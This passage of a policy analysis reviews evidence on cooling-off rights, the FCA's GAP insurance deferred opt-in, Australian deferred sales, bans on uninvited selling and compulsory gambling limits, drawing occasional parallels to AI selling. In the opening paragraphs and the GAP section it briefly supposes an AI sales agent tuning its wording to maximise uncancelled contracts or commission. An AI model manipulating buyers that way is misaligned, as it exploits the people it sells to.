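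In Sovern's survey of sellers, 31% thought the right to cancel made buyers more willing to buy and 58% thought it did not. An AI sales agent could test this by varying its wording across thousands of conversations and keeping whatever produced the most contracts that buyers didn't cancel. It would not have to lie, since "you can always cancel" is true until the deadline.

A right that people seldom use can also protect the seller's reputation. When a borrower sued the American lender First Alliance, its founder pointed out that she had had two separate three-day periods to reject the loan.

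### What happens when a customer tries to cancel

In a survey of people in Victoria who had succeeded in cancelling, three-quarters described the experience as positive and 92% said it had cost them nothing. The survey did not count people who tried and failed. Most of those who succeeded had to deal with the company that had sold them the product, which gave it another chance to persuade them. One introduction agency said that about three clients a month tried to withdraw, and that only one in three went through with it after the agency talked to them. The agency saw these talks as addressing the clients' concerns. A chatbot that handled both sales and cancellations would have a record of what had persuaded each customer the first time.

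Other traders made the right hard to use. One man bought holiday vouchers by telephone and rang the next day to cancel. The company told him he could not do so until the documents arrived by post, when he would be away from home. His sons tried to cancel for him and failed, and he got his money back only with the regulator's help. Used-car dealers could ask buyers to waive the right, and in some places 30% to 40% of sales included a waiver. Buyers usually learned of the waiver when they came to collect the car, and most signed because they wanted to drive it away.

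The Victorian study includes an account from a company that sold courses on getting rich at free seminars, for $3,000 to $6,000 each. Its representative said that the company had once promoted a cooling-off period and about 70% of buyers had asked for a refund. The company did not promote it again. This is one person's recollection of one case, but if it is roughly right, people can overcome their inertia when the purchase is expensive, the excitement fades quickly and they clearly know they can get their money back. The share of regretful buyers who would act, assumed to be only 10% in the earlier model, may therefore be far too low for sales of this kind, though it may still be about right when the seller keeps the notice in small print.

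### Making withdrawal easier, or automatic

The EU's new online withdrawal button lets buyers cancel without talking to the seller. It should help people who find cancelling too hard or feel intimidated, but they made up only about 14% of the survey respondents in Victoria who explained why they had not cancelled. It will help people who never thought of cancelling only if they notice it, and it won't help people who discover a problem after the deadline. All these surveys are older than the button, so they can't measure its effect.

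Hoeppner's proposal to treat silence as withdrawal would also cover people who never think of cancelling. The idea is older than his paper. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, drafted a model law under which people who bought something away from a shop owed nothing unless they later confirmed the purchase in writing. At the 1971 hearings, a New York consumer group urged the FTC to adopt this approach, but the FTC chose a right to cancel.

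Whether it chose well depends largely on why so few people cancel. In the pressured market in the table, presumed withdrawal would release the 19 regretful buyers whom the right to cancel misses. If one in ten of the other 80 failed to confirm, eight people would also lose a purchase they still wanted. In the contented market, presumed withdrawal would release only people who could already get out, and about ten people would lose a purchase they wanted.

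A right to cancel that released more regretful buyers would cost sellers more, so they would probably resist it more than they now resist the existing right. In the 1960s, Amway's lawyer told Congress that the right to cancel would destroy the direct-selling industry. By 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about costs said it had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC reviewed its rule in 2009, only one merchant, a seller of fresh fish, objected. The existing right costs sellers little partly because customers seldom use it.

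Congress also considered making people wait before they were bound. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to require lenders to give borrowers key information at least three days before a loan secured on their home. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with three days to cancel afterwards. They gave no reason for the change in their report.

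## Pauses before a sale and bans on uninvited selling: policy evaluations

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a two-day deferred opt-in for guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance on 1 September 2015. The rule put the wait before the sale and was similar to one that Congress had dropped in 1968. The FCA later used the records of about four million policies to estimate how many sales its rule had prevented.

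### An insurance policy sold with a car

Ordinary motor insurance usually pays only what a car was worth on the day it was stolen or destroyed in a crash. GAP insurance pays some or all of the difference between that sum and either the original price or the amount the owner still owes on the car loan. Suppose someone buys a car for £20,000 and it is stolen two years later, when it is worth £13,000. The motor insurer pays £13,000, and a GAP policy could pay the other £7,000.

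*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem the FCA had found with dealers' sales of GAP cover. Between 2008 and 2012, insurers paid out about £10 in claims for every £100 that dealers' customers spent on it. Of these customers, 59% had not considered buying GAP cover before the day they bought it, and 78% said the salesperson had convinced them. Many did not know that other companies sold the same kind of policy, often for much less.

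The FCA hoped that the written information that dealers now had to provide would give people a reason to shop around, and that the deferred opt-in would give them time to do so.

### Wheel cover as a comparison

Dealers sold 1,012,000 GAP policies in the year before the FCA's rule, 946,000 in the year after it and 996,000 in the year after that. The rule may have had a larger and longer-lasting effect than these totals suggest. More and more people were buying cars on credit, which makes GAP cover more useful, so sales might have grown without the rule.

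To estimate that growth, the FCA's economists used another product that dealers sell alongside cars. Complete wheel protection pays for repairs to tyres and alloy wheels, and the new rule did not apply to it. The FCA's *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/1* (2018) sets out the calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (GAP after − GAP before) − (wheel cover after − wheel cover before).

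The formula compares percentage changes because it uses the logarithms of monthly sales at each dealer's site. In the simplest version, GAP sales at a typical site rose by about 1% after the rule, while wheel cover sales rose by 26%. Since 1.01 divided by 1.26 is 0.80, GAP sales were about 20% lower than if they had grown as fast as wheel cover sales. After adjusting for the price of the car, the length of the cover and other differences, the estimated reduction was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 23%.

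Almost all of the estimated effect is therefore growth that did not happen. The estimate assumes that, without the rule, GAP sales would have grown as fast as wheel cover sales. There is some support for this, because the two had followed similar paths in the two years before the rule, and the economists found no significant effect when they treated the rule as starting a year early. But wheel cover was a much smaller market, with 0.4 million sales in the data against 4.3 million for GAP, and it may have grown after 2015 for reasons that did not apply to GAP. The estimated fall was also smaller, at 14% to 15%, among dealers with complete records for all four years.

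Displacement could have exaggerated the result, because a dealer who can't sell GAP cover on the spot may try harder to sell wheel cover. That would widen the difference in sales between the two products without any customer being more careful. The estimated effect should then have been larger at dealers who sold both products, but it was about 18% there and 23% at dealers who sold only one. Buyers of wheel cover also claimed as often as before, so dealers were probably not pushing it on people with less use for it. The data did not include other extras, such as warranties, although firms told the FCA that dealers had not switched to them. The fall also does not seem to come from dealers giving up on GAP insurance, since few entered or left the market.

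### Where the missing sales went

The fall in dealers' sales was within the range that the FCA had forecast, but it came about in a different way.

| Outcome | FCA's forecast | Estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers' sales, compared with no rule | 10% to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower |
| Share of GAP policies bought separately | 33% to 40% | 8%, up from 6% |
| Dealers' prices, compared with no rule | Unchanged or 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower, but unreliable |
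| Benefit to consumers each year | £31 million to £54 million | £26 million to £28 million |

In the forecast with the largest fall, about 70% of the sales that dealers lost would go to other sellers. Actual separate sales rose by only 24,000 in the first year, from 61,000 to 85,000. Even if all of those extra buyers would otherwise have bought from a dealer, they would account for only 13% of the lost sales. Most of the dealers' other lost customers apparently bought no GAP cover. Brauner and colleagues conclude that when a seller has to introduce people to a product, weakening the seller's advantage mainly reduces purchases and sends few buyers to competitors.

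This is the best evidence so far that a deferred opt-in can stop real sales. It comes from a whole market where customers spent hundreds of pounds of their own money. They did not have to recognise a sales tactic or cancel anything. But some who did not buy the policy may have wanted it and never got round to buying it.

The earlier model shows why the fall in sales leaves the number of persuaded buyers uncertain. The model assumes that 10% of people who wanted the product all along fail to confirm. If 40% of the pitch's effect remains after two days, a 19% fall in sales implies that only about one buyer in six had bought because of the pitch. If 80% remains, the same fall implies that half of buyers had. The sales figures therefore fit both a market where few buyers were persuaded and most of them dropped out during the pause, and one where many were persuaded and most went ahead anyway.

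The pause did little to lower prices. The average policy from a dealer cost £375 before the rule and £379 in the year after it, adjusted for inflation, while the average policy bought elsewhere fell from £186 to £176. The economists' calculation suggests that dealers' prices would have risen slightly more without the rule, but it also shows an equally large "effect" a year before the rule existed, so it is not good evidence that the rule lowered prices. Dealers kept 56% of what customers paid after the rule, down from 58% before it.

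Michel and Stenzel's model suggested that a seller who could no longer rely on excited buyers might cut the price to attract calm ones. That did not happen here, perhaps because the customers who still bought from dealers were those most willing to pay. People who dropped out saved the whole cost of the insurance policy, but those who still bought from dealers paid about as much as before.

### What the pause added to the written information

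The information and the pause began on the same day, so the FCA could not tell from the sales figures how much each contributed. It also used the dates when dealers started and finished each sale to test whether compliance made a difference, but the results were inconclusive. It therefore had to rely on a survey of 1,000 car buyers that PwC Research carried out in February 2018.

Among dealers' customers, 88% found the written information useful and 76% found the time to think useful. Among people who bought their policies elsewhere, the figures were 64% for the information and 83% for the time. These ratings show what customers appreciated, which may not be what changed their decisions. Judging by a short test of facts the information should have contained, few had learned much from it. Nearly all dealers' customers who received the information said they had read it at least briefly, yet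 28% of buyers who had not shopped around did not know they could have bought from another company.

Customers seem to have shopped around more after the rule. The share of dealers' customers who had compared policies rose from 17% in a survey before the rule to 45% in 2018, and the share who named a convincing salesperson as a reason for their choice fell from 78% to 32%. But the two surveys recruited participants differently, and two-thirds of the later buyers had bought GAP insurance before, compared with about a third of the earlier ones. Some of the change may therefore reflect who answered.

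The survey also raises doubts about how people experienced the pause. Only 8% of dealers' customers said they decided after buying the car, and 63% believed they had completed the insurance purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have broken the rule, although the FCA saw no sign that many did. Customers may also have remembered the day they decided rather than the day they signed.

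If the second explanation is right, many customers agreed in the showroom and confirmed through the deferred opt-in two days later without reconsidering. The pause evidently still mattered to some people. Among those who had meant to buy the insurance, remembered a delay and ended up without it, about 40% said they had changed their minds during the process. This group was small, and the survey can't establish why they changed their minds.

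### How much the lost sales were worth

Whether the rule did good depends on which buyers dropped out. Brauner and colleagues distinguish people who did not need GAP insurance, people who would have done better to buy it elsewhere, and people who had good reason to buy it from a dealer, for example because they valued the convenience. They do not know how many of the buyers who dropped out were in each group.

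The estimated benefit of £26 million to £28 million a year depends partly on the FCA's assumption that, before the rule, 20% of dealers' sales went to people who would not have wanted the policy if they had thought about it. The FCA treated the 19.4% fall in sales as the removal of nearly all those mistakes. It measured the benefit as the rise in consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they do pay. On this basis, consumer surplus rose from £80 million to £106 million, which gives the lower estimate. The upper estimate uses a different assumption about customers who switched to other sellers.

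In its original forecast, the FCA assumed that 10% of sales were mistakes. It raised the figure because later evidence suggested that 10% was too low, and it acknowledges that keeping the original figure would probably have reduced the estimated benefit, though not to zero. The new process cost firms £5 million to £8 million to set up and about £1 million a year to run, so the rule could have produced much less benefit than the FCA calculated and still have been worthwhile. But if most of the people who dropped out had good reasons to buy, the rule would have left them worse off.

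If the people who dropped out after the rule had little need for the cover, claims should have risen as a share of premiums, because such people probably seldom claim. First-year claims on dealers' policies did rise, from 2.5% of premiums to 3.1%, but it is hard to attribute the increase to the pause. They had already been rising before 2015, and claims on policies bought elsewhere rose almost as much, from 2.0% to 2.5%.

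### Poor value after the pause

After seven years with the pause, GAP insurance looked no better value than before. The FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024) reports that people paid £308 million for policies in 2022 and that insurers paid out just over 6% of this in claims, compared with the 10% that had prompted the rule. Shopping around would not have helped much, since insurers paid out 6.9% of premiums on separately sold policies and 4.4% on add-ons.

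The FCA found that some GAP insurers were paying 70% of the premium in commission to the businesses that sold the policies. In September 2023 it asked insurers to prove that customers were getting a fair deal. It was not satisfied with their answers, and in February 2024 firms with 80% of the market agreed to stop selling GAP insurance. In May the FCA allowed several of them to start again, with much lower commissions.

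A two-day wait could hardly have solved this problem, because a car buyer who goes home and thinks carefully about a £380 policy still doesn't know how rarely the insurer pays out or how much of the price goes to the dealer. A business that keeps most of the price also has a strong incentive to get better at persuading people, both before and after the pause. Training an AI sales agent to maximise commission would likewise reward it for persuading people. Cutting the commission reduces that reward and also protects customers who never have second thoughts.

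The FCA expected the changes to save customers about £70 million a year. It assumed that payouts would rise from 6.26% to 30% of premiums, an increase equal to 23.74% of £308.4 million, or £73 million. This is a forecast and uses a different method from the estimate for the pause, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that customers had more to gain from a better product than from having to wait before buying it.

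The results so far are difficult to interpret. According to the FCA, claims on separately sold policies were equal to 7% of premiums in 2022, 22% in 2023, 104% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The figure jumped in 2024 because new sales had fallen sharply, reducing premium income, while people with older policies were still making claims, rather than because the policies had become generous. The FCA warns that the latest figures may not yet show the product's real value.

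The FCA has not yet decided the future of the pause. In FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2025), some respondents argued that the 2024 action had made the GAP rules unnecessary. Others said that the product was still poor value in some cases and that people needed encouragement to shop around. The FCA worried that removing the rules might bring back the practices it had just stopped. It left them in place in June 2026 while it collected more data (FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules*, 2026).

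### Australia's four days

Australia applied the same idea to add-on insurance in general. Under its deferred sales model, which began on 5 October 2021, a business that sells someone a product such as a car or a holiday must wait four days before selling them insurance to go with it. According to the Australian Treasury's *Exposure draft legislation* (2026), the delay is meant to let people consider whether the insurance is worth having and compare it with alternatives.

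A general rule delays sales of good products as well as bad ones, so early in 2021 the Australian Treasury asked for evidence of add-on insurance that was such good value that a delay would be inappropriate. It then exempted several classes for five years, including comprehensive motor insurance and the compulsory cover that pays for injuries to other people. The Australian Treasury (2021) argued that consumers and small businesses needed to get insurance in time, and that the rule should not hinder the recovery from COVID-19. The exemptions were due to expire on 5 October 2026, and the Australian Treasury (2026) consulted that summer on draft regulations to extend them to October 2031.

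The danger of leaving people uninsured varies greatly between products. In the British data, about 0.9% of dealers' GAP policies led to a claim in their first year. At that rate, roughly one buyer in 20,000 would need the policy during any two days. Before its rule took effect, the FCA had put possible losses during the wait at between £90,000 and £490,000, which is tiny compared with the estimated benefits. But people need motor insurance before they can drive the car home, so a four-day wait could leave them without a usable car or tempt them to drive without cover.

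Insurers might be able to avoid this problem without an exemption by providing temporary cover immediately and letting it lapse unless the customer confirmed the full policy after four days. Customers would be protected during the wait, and those who did nothing would still not be sold the full policy.

The Financial Rights Legal Centre (2026), an Australian consumer group, argues for a stricter test: the government should exempt a product only on proof that the delay would significantly harm consumers, since the rule only postpones one company's sale by four days. It thinks the exempt products fail this test because people can buy them in competitive markets. The group also complains that it is unclear how the rule applies to extended warranties, which shops sell with goods such as fridges and laptops. This uncertainty could encourage sellers to replace insurance with warranties, because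 a seller who can't offer insurance today may be able to offer a warranty that does much the same thing.

The exemptions partly fit the earlier model, which favours deferred opt-ins for products that sell mainly through persuasion, since few people need persuading to buy motor insurance. The exemptions could also help researchers evaluate the rule if the same dealers sell both exempt and non-exempt insurance. Researchers could compare the two before and after October 2021, much like the British comparison with wheel cover, as long as dealers did not shift their sales efforts from one to the other.

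### A day's wait for risky investments

The FCA uses a shorter pause for some high-risk investments. Since February 2023, people investing with a firm for the first time have had to wait at least 24 hours before they can accept an offer of, for example, crowdfunded shares or peer-to-peer loans. The FCA extended the rule to cryptoassets that October. Firms can use the day to check customers' identities and ask about their knowledge of the risks, so some customers may hardly notice the wait.

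A one-day pause is short if the persuader has changed what someone believes. The two curves fitted earlier to the follow-up studies of AI persuasion imply that 83% to 97% of the persuasive effect would remain after 24 hours. On the model's assumptions, 3% to 17% of persuaded investors would no longer want the investment by then. A day may do more to counter excitement or the fear of missing out.

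The wait also applies only to the first investment with each firm. A persuader could start with a small sum, which the customer has little reason to reconsider during the wait, and ask for a much larger one the following week. Restarting the wait whenever the amount rose sharply would make the rule harder to get round, but it would also inconvenience people who had planned to invest in stages.

### Stopping the conversation

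Both pauses leave the seller free to make the pitch. The FCA also considered banning dealers from selling GAP insurance, which would have removed their advantage completely. Brauner and colleagues give a reason for caution, which is that many people learn about GAP insurance from dealers. Companies that sell it separately told the FCA that their own market might be much smaller without dealers. Banning the pitch for a worthwhile product can therefore also stop some people from hearing about it.

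The argument for a ban is stronger where uninvited selling mostly causes harm. In the Victorian survey, consumers had second thoughts two to three times as often after telephone and doorstep purchases as after buying a used car. Britain has banned most cold calls about pensions since January 2019. Trustees and authorised firms may still call people who have agreed to it or already have a suitable relationship with them. In 2017 the Canadian province of Ontario stopped energy retailers from signing up households at the door, and a year later it banned uninvited doorstep contracts for furnaces, water heaters and similar equipment. Since October 2021, Australia has banned businesses from offering financial products to consumers during uninvited conversations.

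Sellers can get round such bans by getting the customer to make the first contact. A firm banned from ringing people about their pensions can advertise a free pension review and wait for them to ring. A salesperson banned from offering a furnace on the doorstep can offer an inspection and come back by invitation. A fall in reported cold calls would therefore be poor evidence that a ban had worked, unless researchers also counted the contracts and losses that began with an advertisement, an online form or a supposedly free service. Bans may also do little to deter callers who intend to steal a pension, because they were already breaking the law and those abroad have little to fear from a British fine.

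Whether a ban covers selling by AI will depend on its wording. A law that mentions only telephone calls and visits would allow a chatbot to send an uninvited message and begin selling as soon as someone replied. The Australian law also covers other real-time conversations, which seems to include live exchanges with a chatbot. But it depends on whether the customer agreed to the contact, and people may give that agreement along with many others when they open an account. A ban would protect people better if the agreement had to name the kind of product and expired soon. Someone who asked an assistant about roof repairs in March would then not have agreed to let it sell her a loan in October.

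## Compulsory gambling limits: evidence from player accounts and market data

Several European countries cap how much gamblers can spend, whereas pauses and bans on uninvited selling affect when and how people buy but don't limit how much they spend. These hard caps also apply to people who would never set a limit for themselves. Most customers in the trials of voluntary limits did not set one.

### Losses, deposits and stakes

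Suppose a customer pays €200 into an online account, plays slots, bets her winnings again and stops with €150 left. She may have staked €1,000 in total. A deposit limit applies to the €200, a wagering limit to the €1,000 and a loss limit to the €50 she lost. A stake limit applies to each bet separately.

Three things determine how much she can expect to lose:

expected loss = average stake × number of bets × share of stakes the operator keeps.

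A player who makes 500 spins at €5 each loses €100 on average if the operator keeps 4% of stakes. A €2 stake limit reduces that to €40, unless she responds by playing 1,250 spins, which brings her average loss back to €100. She can't get around a loss limit by playing more, because it caps the amount she loses.

Norway's stake limit for slot games depends on the speed of the game. Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-setting in online gambling* that the highest stake, in kroner, is ten times the length of a game in seconds, up to NOK 100 (about €8.50). A five-second game therefore has a limit of NOK 50, and nobody can stake more than NOK 10 a second, however fast the game is.

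### One operator or the whole market

Marionneau and colleagues reviewed the law on online gambling in 30 European countries as of autumn 2024. Twenty-seven had limits of some kind, but often operators only had to offer customers the option of setting one. Eleven countries had compulsory limits, and seven set a legal maximum on deposits or losses. Where the law set no maximum, customers might have to choose a limit before playing, but some operators allowed limits of millions of euros a month.

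A legal maximum is also less effective if it applies to each operator separately. The Dutch limit for established customers over 25 was €700 a month, so someone with accounts at three operators could deposit €2,100 a month. Only Norway, Finland and Germany had broader systems.

| Country | Main monthly maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) in losses, and NOK 7,500 (about €640) on online casino games | Each of the two state-controlled operators separately |
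| Finland | €2,000 in losses, and no more than €500 in a day | Fast games at the single state operator |
| Germany | €1,000 in deposits | All licensed online operators together, except for some lotteries |

Norway and Finland can apply one limit to all of a customer's legal gambling fairly easily because one or two operators hold all the records. Germany has dozens of private operators, so its gambling authority keeps a central register of customers' limits. Without it, a customer could deposit the €1,000 monthly maximum with each of the 30 licensed sports-betting firms, for a total of €30,000 a month.

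The German rules are also designed to avoid suggesting a high figure. When customers register, they enter a monthly limit without seeing the maximum, which appears only if they enter more than €1,000. Similarly, bet365 tested removing the highest amounts from its menu.

German customers can ask for a higher deposit limit, but the authority decides whether to grant it. Customers must prove their financial standing every year and accept a loss limit of at most a fifth of the new deposit limit. Operators must not advertise the option, and no more than 1% of an operator's active customers may have a limit above €10,000. This procedure gives a persuader little influence over whether the limit is raised.

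Marionneau and colleagues found little research on how well any of these systems work, and called for an evaluation of Germany's in particular. They expected a Finnish reform planned for 2027 to replace the single national limit with separate limits at each operator.

### Reaching a limit in Norway

Norsk Tipping, Norway's main state operator, introduced its NOK 20,000 monthly loss limit across all its games in October 2016. For riskier games, customers also had to choose a personal limit at or below the maximum. A month later the operator sent a survey to 25,000 customers, and 2,352 replied.

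About a third of those who replied (752 people) had reached their compulsory personal limit in October, although respondents may not have been typical customers. Over 70% of those who reached their limit said they had waited until it reset before playing again. Among customers whom the operator's software rated as high-risk, 16% said they had gambled with another company after reaching the limit, compared with 6% of low-risk customers. Most customers liked the new limit, including 67% of the high-risk group.

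The operator's systems enforced the limit, so it almost certainly stopped people from playing there. The survey is much weaker evidence about what they did next. Fewer than one customer in ten answered, and those who had moved to a foreign site may have been less willing to reply or to admit it. There was also no similar group without a limit, so the survey can't show how much the limit reduced people's total losses.

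### Slot machines in Finland

Finland applied its loss limits to slot machines in September 2021. In *The implementation of mandatory identification in land-based electronic gambling machines* (2025), Selin, Marionneau and colleagues studied the accounts of 28,351 slot machine players. The limits were associated with a €25 fall in the average player's monthly losses, after adjusting for age, sex and when players first identified themselves. The researchers think the limits reduced losses mechanically, without changing how much people wanted to gamble.

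An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If the limits affected only one player in 20, a €25 fall in the average monthly loss would mean that those players each lost €500 less a month. The study does not report how many players reached a limit.

The €25 change is associated with the limits, but they may not have caused all of it. The limits applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and Finland was also removing machines and reopening after COVID-19 closures. Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of limiting access to gambling*, provide some evidence that the limits had an effect. They tracked two neighbouring regions that had closed their machines for different lengths of time, and machine gambling dropped sharply in both in September 2021. Local closures therefore probably don't explain the fall, though another national change might.

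The Finnish records also show why gambling limits require players to be identified. Before 2021, players could use a machine anonymously or identify themselves, and only about 10% of machine gambling took place under a player's account. When identification became compulsory and machines reopened, the recorded losses of people who had already been identifying themselves doubled. Selin and colleagues infer that these people had previously played anonymously about half the time.

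People who first registered after identification became compulsory lost an average of €32 a month more than those who had registered voluntarily before. A limit that applied only to volunteers would have missed many of the largest losses. A cap on what AI agents may sell to one person would have the same problem unless sellers or banks could recognise that person across different shops and chatbots. That would mean collecting more data about everyone's purchases.

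### High limits and heavy gambling

Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races in Norway, has had compulsory loss limits since 2021. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) compared the 2021 loss limits of 104,413 customers with their gambling two years later.

| Last monthly limit in 2021 | Customers | Average loss in 2023 | Rated moderate or high risk in 2023 |
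|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen, so a default of NOK 5,000 | 15,722 | NOK 4,447 | 4.4% |
| Up to NOK 5,000 | 70,010 | NOK 3,063 | 2.0% |
| NOK 5,001 to 12,000 | 6,941 | NOK 17,338 | 20.2% |
| NOK 12,001 to 20,000 | 11,478 | NOK 40,173 | 46.0% |

The table leaves out 262 people who had limits above NOK 20,000, mostly because the operator let customers carry over unused allowance.

Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a maximum of NOK 5,000 a month might protect people in the long term. In their study, the size of a customer's limit predicted later gambling, but people who expect to bet heavily have good reason to choose a high limit, so the limit itself may have had little effect on their losses. Customers with limits of NOK 12,001 to 20,000 lost an average of about NOK 3,350 a month, far less than they were allowed to. Some of them may have reached the limit in bad months, but the study did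 not record this.

The link between limits and risk ratings also exists partly because the operator's software uses changes in limits as one factor in rating customers. A high limit is still a useful warning sign that could prompt the operator to contact a customer. Researchers would need to assign limits at random to show the effect of a lower limit.

### Britain's limit on slot stakes

Britain limits the stake on each spin of an online slot, but not the number of spins or total losses. The maximum stake has been £5 for adults since 9 April 2025 and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025. Figures in the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) allow a comparison between the first three months of 2026 and the same months of 2025, just before the limits began.

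| Online slots at the largest operators | January to March 2026 | Change from a year before |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after paying out winnings | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Revenue per session | £3.82 | −5% |

These figures imply that customers lost an average of about 3.1p a spin in 2026, up from 2.9p a year earlier. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, found that British operators kept 4.2% of what customers staked on slots, casino games and bingo in the year to June 2019. If that is still about right for slots, the average stake in early 2026 was roughly 75p. With an average that low, a £5 limit can't affect most spins, so revenue could grow despite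 it.

Revenue might have grown faster without the limit. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reports that people were moving towards casino products generally. In the year to March 2026, British online casino revenue rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion, while online betting revenue fell 6.6%.

Revenue also doesn't show who is losing the money. Suppose one of an operator's 100 customers loses £1,000 a month and the other 99 lose £10 each, so monthly revenue is £1,990. If a limit cuts the heavy gambler's loss to £600 while the others start losing £16 each, revenue rises by about 10% even though the person most likely to be in trouble is losing much less. Revenue would rise by about the same amount if the heavy gambler lost £1,200 and the others still lost £10 each.

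In Forrest and McHale's data, the 1% of slot customers who staked the most, at least £89,000 each over the year, provided 41% of operators' slot revenue. A stake limit could therefore greatly reduce harm among these people with only a modest fall in total revenue, and growth elsewhere could hide that fall.

Some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, which may explain the fall in sessions longer than an hour. If an operator starts treating a short pause as the end of a session, one long session becomes two short ones, so long sessions fall and total sessions rise without anyone playing differently. The published figures show both changes. Spins per active account, which do not depend on how operators define a session, rose by about 1%.

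Operators' contacts with customers about their gambling rose 32%, but this figure is also hard to interpret. Several operators had adjusted the software that checks for signs of harm, so it sent more automated messages.

A better test would estimate what would have happened without the limit, as the FCA did by comparing GAP insurance with wheel cover. Other online casino games are a poor comparison because, according to the law firm Wiggin, Britain extended its ban on features that speed up play to all online gambling products on 17 January 2025, during the earlier of the two quarters. Customers just under and just over 25 might be a better comparison, since they are otherwise very similar but face limits of £2 and £5 respectively. If the tighter limit reduces losses, average losses should rise abruptly at 25.

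The National Centre for Social Research is evaluating the stake limits and several other reforms for the government and the regulator. The Gambling Commission said in *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026) that the work included interviews, diaries kept by young gamblers, surveys and data from several operators, and that it planned to publish a report by the end of 2026. The report did not appear to be out in early December. The Commission has stopped publishing the data set behind the table, so the figures for early 2026 are the last in the series.

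### Displacement to other games

The best causal evidence on whether restrictions lead people to gamble elsewhere comes from the closure of slot machines in Finland. Closing a machine is different from limiting a player's losses, but both raise this concern.

Buri and colleagues used two natural experiments. In the winter of 2020–21, Central Finland closed its slot machines because of COVID-19, while neighbouring North Savo kept them open. Total stakes with the state operator fell by 36% in Central Finland compared with North Savo. Stakes on other land-based games rose by 6%, and online gambling did not change significantly. Once the machines reopened, gambling soon returned to the level expected from North Savo, so several months without slot machines had not changed people's habits.

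The other experiment used the closure of machines at 486 shops, bars and other outlets in 2022 and 2023. Buri and colleagues compared 14,830 players who had used these outlets with 324,439 who had not. The outlets had accounted for an average of 45% of the affected players' machine gambling, which fell by only about 15% after the closures. Roughly two-thirds of their play at these outlets had therefore moved to other machines. Very little moved to other kinds of game, and total stakes fell by 6%.

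| Players, by earlier machine gambling | Change in machine gambling | Change in other gambling | Change in total stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest fifth | −58% | No significant change | −14% |
| Heaviest fifth | −13% | +8% | −6% |

The heaviest players replaced more of the gambling they had lost to the closures, but still gambled less overall. The reduction in money terms was larger for them than for the lightest players, because they had been gambling more than 100 times as much. Before the closures, the affected players' gambling had followed the same trend as everyone else's, which supports the view that the closures caused the reduction.

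People seem to switch readily to something almost identical and less readily to something different. If a rule covered only one roofing company's chatbot, customers might therefore just switch to another company's chatbot, while a rule for all roofing sales would leave fewer close substitutes. Finland's loss limit prevents this kind of switching better than a closure does, because a player who reaches the limit can't move to another machine.

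An earlier British rule slowed down online slots, and the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found no sizeable shift to other gambling products afterwards. But slot revenue kept rising, and spins in a sample of operators increased from 35.6 billion in the six months before the changes to 36.5 billion in the six months after. Since slots had not lost revenue that could have moved elsewhere, the finding is weak evidence of what people would do under a limit that reduced their play.

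### Unlicensed sites

None of these studies could directly measure gambling on unlicensed sites, where national limits do not apply. Buri and colleagues cite an estimate that foreign sites take about half of Finland's online gambling, and heavy gamblers are especially likely to use them. Google searches for online casinos did not rise in Central Finland compared with North Savo during the closures. This suggests that few people switched to online casinos, but a small number of heavy gamblers could have moved a lot of money there without noticeably affecting searches.

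In Britain, some people use illegal sites to avoid limits. SBC News (2025) lists the absence of stake limits among the reasons people give, along with better odds, payment in cryptocurrency and weak identity checks. The *UKGC Study* (2026) reports bank data showing that 91% of people who made repeated payments to illegal sites also used licensed operators. In the same study, 45% had scores on a standard questionnaire that indicate problem gambling.

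A limit on licensed sites can't cap the total losses of people who also gamble on illegal ones. But their use of illegal sites doesn't show that limits drove them there, since they may have gone for the odds or the games. A Gambling Commission analysis found no evidence of persistent growth in the use of illegal sites, although such trends are hard to measure because some people disguise their location online.

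A limit can still be useful if some gambling moves elsewhere, but losses that move to illegal sites may do more harm than before, because illegal operators have no reason to check whether customers have excluded themselves or can afford to play. Banks could reduce the problem by blocking payments to known illegal sites, but cryptocurrency payments would still get through.

### A few customers and most of the revenue

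Operators have strong reasons to resist effective limits. Forrest and McHale studied 139,152 accounts at seven British operators, weighted to represent about ten million. Across all kinds of online gambling, the 1% of customers who staked the most provided 37% of revenue, the top 5% provided 67%, and the less active half provided about 0.5%. If a limit halved what operators earned from the top 1%, they would lose nearly a fifth of their revenue, although the other 99% of customers would notice no change.

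These figures count accounts at separate operators, so someone who gambles heavily on several sites appears as several smaller customers. Heavy spending is one of the strongest indicators of harm, although high stakes do not prove it, because some people can afford their losses. Forrest and McHale warn that the industry's dependence on heavy spenders threatens its public acceptance.

Organisations outside the gambling industry can also come to depend on gamblers' losses. British horse racing receives about 10% of bookmakers' net revenue from bets on its races. About 60,000 people, the top 1% of those who bet on horses with the seven operators, provided more than half of that revenue. A strict loss limit would therefore reduce the sport's prize money as well as the operators' profits, which gives racing a reason to join the gambling industry in opposing the limit.

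Britain has chosen to check its heaviest spenders' finances instead of setting a general limit on losses. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the regulator decided in July to introduce the checks in stages. The checks would spare light gamblers the inconvenience, but they do not themselves limit losses. Their effect depends on what the operator has to do when a customer appears to be in financial trouble.

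Sellers who use AI could also earn most of their profit from a few people who buy again and again, if their systems learn which customers respond best to persuasion. A trial that reported only average spending could then miss both the harm to these people and the benefit of a cap, so it would also need to report how much the biggest spenders lost.

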